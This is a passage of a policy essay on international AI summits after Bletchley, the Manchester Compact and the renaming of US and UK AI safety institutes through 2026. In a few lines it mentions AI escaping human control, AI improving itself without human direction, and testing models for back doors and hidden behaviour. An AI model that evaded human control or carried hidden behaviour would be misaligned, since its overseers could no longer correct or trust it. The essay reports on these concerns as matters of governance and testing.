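India hosted the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country. It had scheduled the meeting for 16 to 20 February 2026, according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The agenda had seven parts, which Nadesalingam's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* describes as ranging from human capital and inclusion to economic growth and the social uses of AI. One part was safe and trusted AI, so safety again had a formal place, though a small one.

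The closing declaration in New Delhi was broad enough for both the United States and China to sign, and it contained voluntary initiatives but no binding commitments. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. Its signature this time suggests that the text required little of its signatories, though the American government may also have valued good relations with India.

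### Did the critics of Bletchley change the hosts' minds?

Days after the summit ended, the French institute IRIS published a commentary with "smart lobbying" in its title. It wanted governments to address manipulation and the broader problem of making models reliable. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributes the shift towards catastrophic risk after ChatGPT partly to the influence of American technology companies. The same commentary complained that British visas took three weeks on average and that people from poorer countries often could not afford the journey, and it called for future summits to be far more inclusive.

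Later hosts used very similar language. In *The Paris AI Action Summit*, von Thun and Nie quote the French government as saying it wanted to "deliver the critical public goods needed to align AI with the public interest". The signatories of the Paris statement listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities, a subject that the open letter had raised but the Bletchley Declaration did not address. In New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that AI would benefit the world only if its makers shared it and opened their code.

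This agreement doesn't show that one side persuaded the other. No French or Indian organiser seems to have said publicly that the charge of capture at Bletchley was a reason for changing course. France held these views before the Bletchley summit. Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and French governments had backed open-source software as a basis of national sovereignty for at least a decade. They wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, and they feared that concentration would keep challengers to the American giants out of the market. France also had its own challenger, Mistral. The French government would probably have objected to a summit series built around the safety of closed American models even if The Citizens and the Trades Union Congress had never complained.

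Money was another motive. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion investment fund for Europe. It would have been awkward to focus on the catastrophic risks of AI at a meeting to which the world's investors had been invited.

The change of government in Washington explains some of what happened in Paris but not the new direction. The Carnegie Endowment described the French position in July 2024, four months before Donald Trump won the election, and Bouverot had already been at work for some time. Trump's victory came too late to give France the idea of an "action" summit, but it does help explain the demands over the text, the refusal to sign and perhaps how bluntly people dismissed safety at the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated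 how far and how fast governments were adjusting to the new administration.

India had a simpler reason to widen the agenda. A country without a frontier lab has little say over how OpenAI trains its next model, but much more over how its own hospitals and schools use AI. It may also worry more about getting access to the technology than about slowing it down. Most countries are in this position, so as the summits grew, their interests would have moved the agenda towards access and growth even if no one had accused the labs of anything.

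The critics may still have had a small effect. A host who wanted a broader summit for commercial reasons could use their arguments to present it as a fairer one. But the case for a larger effect depends on private conversations that nobody has reported.

### Vance and the "massive incumbent"

On 11 February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, used the capture argument at the Paris summit. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than AI safety, which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". He argued that the people demanding the strictest rules were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. TIME's *JD Vance Rails Against ‘Excessive’ AI Regulation at Paris Summit* includes a recording in which he says that "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit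 the public or the incumbent.

Vance named no company. He made the same argument that Yann LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz had made in 2023, which had now become the American government's position. The organisers of the open letter could also have agreed that the question was fair.

As a remedy, the letter's signatories wanted more rules, written with the people affected, while Vance wanted fewer. Yet he also promised American workers a seat at the table in all major federal decisions on AI, according to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025). Unions had asked Sunak for almost the same thing. But being included helps workers less if the government has already decided against regulating the software that might be used to dismiss them.

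This reflects a dispute about how a few companies became so powerful. Amba Kak had told the leaders at Bletchley that the situation had deteriorated "because of the delayed action of regulators" (AI Now Institute, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). Vance argued that regulation itself protects the powerful. He pointed to the European Union's data protection law, which he said forces small firms to pay endless compliance costs or block European users. Both could be right about different periods. The largest technology companies accumulated their data, computing power and money under few rules, and expensive rules introduced afterwards could make it harder for anyone to catch up.

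Vance's use of the argument was also selective. He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, some of which are the world's biggest incumbents. A large American firm that did not want regulation would have found little to dislike in the speech. Its central claim, that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, is the type of argument that Birhane and colleagues found most often in news reports of corporate capture. The claim may still be true, but a politician can attack capture and give most of an industry what it wants in the same speech.

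*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech as a break with the "pessimistic and foreboding" tone of earlier summits. It claimed that "anti-innovation interest groups" had used those summits to try to slow or pause AI development. So by early 2025 people had accused Bletchley of serving both the AI industry and its opponents. Both accusations rest largely on the summit's subject, which is poor evidence of who chose it.

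In *Emergency blog post*, written at the airport in Paris, Miles Brundage gave Vance a more careful answer. Brundage had worked on policy at OpenAI and had left partly so that people would take his views more seriously. He agreed that governments should guard against capture by industry, and thought Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks, since the speech had not dismissed safety entirely. But he pointed out that many people outside the big companies were also warning about serious risks in the near future, and he thought the international safety report in particular was well protected from industry influence. He added that company leaders had little to gain from raising the alarm under the Trump administration but kept doing so.

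The point about company leaders weakens the theory that talk of catastrophe is only a way to win over governments. It doesn't rule out every commercial motive, because warnings can still attract investors and employees when ministers have stopped listening. The scientists' independence is a better reply to Vance. If a company asks for a rule and independent experts also recommend it, the company's motives are weak evidence about whether the rule is a good idea.

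### Did a wider agenda weaken the companies?

Nobody has published figures that would allow a proper comparison of attendance across the summits. At Bletchley, industry had a third of the entries on the guest list. For Paris there is a total but no reliable breakdown. For New Delhi, Nadesalingam, a university teacher arguing for academics to have a bigger role, counted around 150 academics against "many hundreds" from industry. He gave no source, and he counted people, whereas the entries on the Bletchley list are organisations. His figures also leave out unions and campaign groups.

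His account of who got access is more useful than his numbers. Before the summit, Modi and senior ministers appeared in discussions with the heads of Indian technology companies, including Wipro and Mindtree. Modi later held a separate roundtable with chief executives, and the organisers gave universities nothing similar. Nadesalingam thought the rows of corporate stands made the summits look like a trade fair where companies lobby governments to buy more AI. Sunak's critics had complained that Bletchley shut people out. Far more people attended in New Delhi, but the most valuable meetings were still private ones with executives.

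The investments announced at the two summits also gave companies a kind of influence they hadn't had at Bletchley. Besides the European announcements in Paris, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani presented AI investment plans of about $110 billion and $100 billion during the week of the New Delhi summit. A government that has just celebrated such a promise has a strong reason to keep the investor happy. However, these investors were mostly not the three leading labs. The wider agenda seems to have spread corporate influence among more companies, including data centre builders, national champions and makers of open models. If so, the three labs had less control over the conversation, though industry as a whole probably had more.

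The Paris summit produced two public-interest institutions, Current AI and ROOST. Current AI funds AI tools and data meant for public use, and ROOST makes open software that helps keep people safe online. A member of Macron's group of technology advisers, writing for the British consultancy Public Digital (2025), called their creation the summit's most far-reaching outcome and saw in them a commitment to open standards that many countries could share. Both were supposed to offer an alternative to the big companies, but they took money from those companies. Google was among the backers of both, and OpenAI was a founding partner of ROOST.

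Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports a similarly mixed verdict from people who attended. They found the talk of AI as an open, public asset promising, but saw little that would stop power from concentrating further in a few corporations and countries, and they worried about a push towards deregulation. A few weeks earlier, Von Thun and Nie of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had warned that the summit would fail unless it confronted Big Tech's dominance.

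Tech Policy Press' *The Paris AI Action Summit* views the summit more favorably. It grants that these conferences can easily look like lobbying opportunities for corporations, but notes that French officials had also taken up the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement whose promises include connecting the 2.6 billion people still offline. It treats Paris as one step in a longer diplomatic process and suggests that only people who follow that process closely could tell whether the summit had succeeded. That view is fair, but it also makes it very hard to tell if the summit failed.

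The leading labs kept their access to governments after the summits moved away from safety. In June 2026 France hosted the G7 at Évian-les-Bains and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with national leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* called this unprecedented. It also described a new AI for Good Global Commission, which pairs chief executives with heads of state. Because the technology has become so important, governments now want the labs at meetings about growth as well as danger, so the labs' access was never specific to the frontier agenda.

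### The labs' complaint about Paris

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticised the new direction in a public statement on the day of Vance's speech, calling the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to pay more attention to the security risks of advanced AI and the economic disruption it could cause, and democracies to stay ahead in building it. An organiser of the 2023 open letter had used the same phrase about Bletchley.

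Amodei's statement confirms that Anthropic preferred meetings closer to Bletchley's subject, as its critics had assumed. But it is one lab's opinion, given 15 months after Bletchley, so it cannot show what OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted in the summer of 2023 or what any of the labs asked for.

Anthropic did not get its way in Paris. The French government held the different kind of summit it wanted, even though the same companies attended with much more money behind them than at Bletchley. If the labs could set an international summit's agenda against the host's wishes, they should have been able to do it in Paris. That makes it more likely that Sunak's own wishes were essential at Bletchley, although the labs may have helped to form them. The comparison isn't perfect, because France had a long-standing AI policy of its own, while Sunak's government was still forming its views.

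Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to bring extreme risk back into the New Delhi summit alongside economic growth, inclusion and harms to society, advice that the planners of Bletchley would have welcomed. He argued that mixing these subjects would set the people who care about each against one another and produce weak agreements on all of them. He preferred a separate process for safety and security, with technical and security experts closely involved. He also thought the Trump administration would accept narrow cooperation on the most advanced models more readily than broad regulation of society. This is a reasonable case for a narrow meeting, and it comes from a researcher outside the labs. It would still leave unions and campaigners waiting for a summit about their concerns, and Paris had just shown that a broad summit might not address those concerns either.

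### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from the Swiss communications office. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has given equal weight to prosperity and to safe, responsible use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, will help shape it. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society will be able to take part in consultations at a series of events beforehand. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants to make the participation of developing countries one of the main questions, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

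Switzerland has come closest to answering the charge of corporate influence directly. The Swiss government had originally expected to cover the costs from existing budgets and from outside contributions and sponsorship. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), ministers put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that financial contributions would not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. They did not mention Bletchley, and any careful host might promise the same. The promise also covers only financial influence, whereas the accusation against the labs in 2023 was that they had influence through their access to the government, not that they had funded the summit.

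Britain plans to return to its original subject through the G20, a group of large economies. In September 2026 Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and presented the country as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named the agreement the Manchester Compact. He will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

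Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office published:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

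This is much closer to Bletchley than to Paris or New Delhi. The list omits bias, working conditions and market power, at least by name. It also differs greatly from the G20's most recent text on the subject. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a September meeting in North Carolina, emphasises productivity, competitiveness and the revival of factories. Burnham will have to persuade governments that signed up to the compact to commit to control of AI in 2027.

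Burnham has better evidence than Sunak had. The UK institute warned him in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A cyberattack had also just hit Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. Both give him reasons for a frontier agenda that don't depend on a lab's lobbying.

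Even so, Burnham is reported to have consulted some of the same people as Sunak. On Saturday 28 November, two days before he announced the plan, he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Sunak met all three in Downing Street in May 2023. Burnham's office says that he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what their own research was showing, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The other named source of advice is the UK institute, which will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has asked the companies to work with the institute on these proposals.

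The announcement mentions no conversation with a union, a consumer group or a civil society organisation. Nearly a year remains to hold such conversations. The prime minister, who fears that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, also has good reason to ask the people building it. But Sunak's government also consulted widely in 2023, after it had settled the summit's objectives.

The companies can also point to a separate agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, which sets out ten principles for the responsible development of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed it in early December. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit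 that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles. They are not part of the Manchester Compact, but British officials drafting the compact could find it convenient to borrow wording that the largest developers have already accepted, much as their predecessors did with the definition of frontier AI.

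## Safety institutes in the United States and elsewhere

During the Bletchley summit, the American government announced its own AI Safety Institute, to be housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Like its British counterpart, the American institute would test advanced models only with the developers' consent. It soon faced accusations similar to those made against the British institute.

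### The objections to Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to an important post at the institute. Christiano had sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board. The employees feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had reportedly ordered the hire herself, and one source said the department had rushed the process so that nobody knew until that day.

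The revolt is not well documented. This account depends on at least two anonymous sources, VentureBeat did not report how many people had threatened to leave, and nobody at NIST seems to have resigned publicly over the matter. It is well documented that Raimondo appointed Christiano the following month. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* includes the official defence, that the institute needed the country's "top talent" and had picked the best people in their fields.

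Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano in VentureBeat, calling him "extremely qualified" to work on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST. The order's tight deadlines also required fast hiring. But Kaushik sympathised with the scientists, because NIST had always carefully measured things that exist and now had to build tests for "hypothetical risks". That objection is better than the one about Christiano's beliefs, because it would apply to anyone in the job.

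The complaint in the report was that a movement preoccupied with catastrophe would neglect bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Nobody in the report accused Christiano of serving OpenAI, his former employer. The Citizens had made the same complaint in Britain, along with another about the labs.

A complaint about the institute's grants has firmer support. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties sent NIST a signed letter criticising its lack of transparency and its failure to announce a competition for planned research funding. They were concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism and the AI industry. NIST could have answered them by holding an open competition.

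### Ted Cruz and the British think tank

On 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general, Merrick Garland, to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank whose researchers had helped to define "frontier AI". Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the centre should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires this of people who engage in political activity for a foreign principal, which can be a private organisation based abroad, so Cruz did not have to prove that the British government controlled the centre.

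Cruz's letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) gives more detail about influence than most of the British accusations. The centre had sent comments to federal agencies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, and its staff had lobbied in Washington. It belonged to the American institute's consortium, and NIST cited it several times in draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. That same week, it was holding a conference in San Francisco with the UK institute on the companies' safety frameworks. Cruz had identified a real channel through which the same small group of experts reached both governments. But none of this proves that the centre changed American policy, and it is normal for think tanks to comment on drafts.

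He was much less reliable on what these experts wanted. He called the UK institute Britain's "AI regulator", although it had no regulatory power. He wrote that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it had listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He treated "safety" as a matter of disinformation, bias and the environment, and feared that it would lead to censorship. British critics had made nearly the opposite complaint, that such experts neglected bias and jobs. The centre's work on frontier models fits their complaint far better than his.

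Cruz presented American AI companies as the victims. He did not accuse the labs of capturing anyone or mention effective altruism. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), the press release that accompanied the letter, blamed Europeans for trying to "hamstring" American development. The centre told Reuters it knew of the request. The Department of Justice does not seem to have acted on it publicly.

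### From safety to standards

The American institute nearly closed soon after Trump took office. Fortune (2025) reported in February that planned layoffs of recent hires could shut it down, since most of its staff were still on probation. It survived, but the administration left it out of the Paris summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published on 29 May. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the new name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If Axios had the earlier plan right, the word "safety" was removed from the new name between those dates.

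Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. He wanted the centre to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These are Cruz's themes, though Lutnick did not cite him. Like Cruz, he wrote nothing about effective altruism or about companies capturing the institute. He made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, which suggests that he was not trying to prevent capture.

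The centre's tasks changed less than Lutnick's language suggests. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bletchley's guests had discussed the first two at their roundtable on misuse. His list did not include loss of control, the other main subject at Bletchley. A new task was to examine the AI systems of America's adversaries for back doors and other hidden behaviour.

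Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, thanks to support from both parties and from industry. Carvao (2025) thought the name marked a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie was right about the daily work, at least at first. NIST (2025) reported in September that the centre and the UK institute had together found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. But Carvao's reading fits Lutnick's words better.

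### From safety to security

Britain had renamed its institute four months earlier. On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Peter Kyle announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud and abuse children. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

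Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. His team had indeed begun with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that Sunak had also given the institute social questions to study. It had invited grant applications for research on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce bias when transport and emergency services use it. If the institute stopped that research, its work did change.

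Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to be concerned with AI escaping human control. Kyle (2025) contradicted this in a letter to Chi Onwurah ten days after the announcement, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government must not ignore them. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds technical remedies. The government had used the same division of labour to defend the summit's scope in 2023. Kyle had also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", so its work would cover both the three closed labs and their open rivals.

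People who had found Bletchley too narrow disliked the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and that it was unclear who would now deal with them. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, experts described a pivot from safety to national security. But Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence, though she feared that superficial checks would pass unsafe systems. She wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

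The government had made that demand harder to satisfy on the same day. In the press release about the new name, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A separate government unit negotiated the partnership, and nothing in the press release suggests that the partnership affected the institute's tests. Still, the government now wanted Anthropic as a partner while its institute was examining Anthropic's models.

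Critics of Bletchley had been asking for a broader remit for more than a year, but the government removed most of the breadth the remit already had. Defenders of the old focus had less reason to object. Hogarth called the change the next stage of the same work, and Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep working closely with the institute.

### Other countries' designs

Several other governments set up comparable bodies in 2024 and early 2025, but few copied the British design.

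| Body | Form | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Hosted by a government technology agency | No |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | A research centre at a university | No |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Part of a state research institute | No |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | A government office that also funds outside research | No |
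| India's AI Safety Institute | A network of universities and other institutions | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | An association of existing research bodies | No |

The European Union has gone furthest towards what the Bletchley critics wanted. The AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, and the Commission can fine developers who break the law. The AI Act also requires the scientific experts who advise the office to be independent of any AI provider, which directly guards against the kind of ties The Citizens had complained about. The act covers hiring, credit and policing as well as frontier AI. But the Commission had proposed it in 2021, so neither its breadth nor its legal force was a reaction to Bletchley.

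The founders of India's institute also chose a wider remit. Their plans covered bias, privacy and tools suited to Indian languages and conditions, and they presented this as a response to local needs, not as a way to keep companies at a distance. By contrast, the director of South Korea's institute described it at its launch in November 2024 as a partner that would help companies compete, rather than a regulator.

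China's association has both "safety" and "development" in its name. Some of the scientists involved, such as the Tsinghua University computer scientist Andrew Yao, had warned about catastrophic risk from AI for years. They had exchanged views with Western researchers like Yoshua Bengio, so they did not reach their concerns entirely independently. But OpenAI and Anthropic had no obvious way to set Tsinghua's priorities, which makes it harder to attribute all official interest in frontier AI to the labs' lobbying.

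None of the founders of these bodies seems to have given the accusations about Bletchley as a reason for the design.

### The international network

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, but not China or India.

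The members planned joint tests of models and promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. This was a little wider than Bletchley's main subjects. The conference that Cruz objected to began in the same city on the day the meeting ended, so government officials could go straight from a meeting of public institutes to one with AI companies. The timing was convenient for everyone, and it also shows how easily the companies could reach the people who test their models.

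In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the words "safety" and "institutes". The new name describes the technical work fairly well, and it also suited the American and British members, which no longer had "safety" in their own names. No member seems to have publicly described the change as a response to charges of capture.

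### Why the names changed

Lutnick made the American centre the industry's contact point, and Kyle dropped bias from the British institute's work on the day he announced a deal with Anthropic. If the accusations about Bletchley had caused these changes, the governments would probably have moved their institutes further from the companies instead, or given them more to do about present harms.

The change of government explains much more in Washington. Within days of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had led to the institute's creation. Lutnick's complaints about censorship and foreign rules came from his party's wider opposition to technology regulation. The earlier attacks on effective altruists may have made the institute easier to attack, but the public documents don't show that they did.

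A change of government explains the timing less well in Britain, where Labour had already been in power for seven months. Kyle gave growth and national security as his reasons. Meyer suspected that Britain was following Trump, and the dates support this, because the government had refused to sign the Paris statement that same week. But Kyle also wrote to Onwurah that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months, and his institute was in a position to know this. Either concern about national security or a wish to follow Trump could have led to the press release.

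The subjects the two governments kept may be more informative than the ones they dropped. Lutnick had no sympathy for effective altruism or for Biden's policy and could have told the centre to ignore catastrophic risk, but he still put cyberattacks and biological weapons first. This supports the view that security officials would have wanted these subjects at Bletchley whatever the labs had said. It is not conclusive, because he inherited a staff and agreements that Biden's officials had built around the same risks. His list no longer included loss of control, the subject most closely tied to AI researchers and the labs.

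### Secrecy and testing in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration wanted more testing of AI models. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had also renegotiated the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the increase in testing a sharp change for a White House that had preferred rapid innovation without guardrails.

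In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but replaced him within days with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

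Burns had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the reported objection was only to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The objection therefore more likely came from a quarrel with Anthropic than from a strict rule against conflicts of interest. Fall also resigned after a few months, leaving the director of NIST in temporary charge.

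In June the centre was reportedly told to stop publishing its test results. Trump had just signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the need for security but wanted the centre to publish its research where possible. He valued its public reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models and argued that open findings help everyone who tests AI.

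The rules for testing also became secret. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Organisations from the left and the right wrote jointly to ask for its release.

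This arrangement gives critics who allege capture a stronger case than anything about the Bletchley guest list. In 2023 anyone could read what the companies and governments had signed, and complain that it was weak. Under the American framework, the companies under review know the rules but the public does not. There may be good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, but they hardly apply to basic terms such as which models need a review and what happens if one fails. The secrecy doesn't prove that the rules favour the companies, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they do.

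By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

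Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, describes the fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, although most of the leading labs are American. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. It might want a stronger examiner because it takes the risks seriously, or because a respected government test is good for business.

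The centre still publishes some information. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI systems add to what people can do, but guidance on testing does not provide the results for particular models.

Outsiders now depend largely on Britain for published test results, such as its institute's December report on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models. But the institute's access is less secure than ministers have suggested. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), and people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models in future. On the day Semafor's report appeared, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had examined security incidents at OpenAI,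 so the company could still choose who inspected its work.
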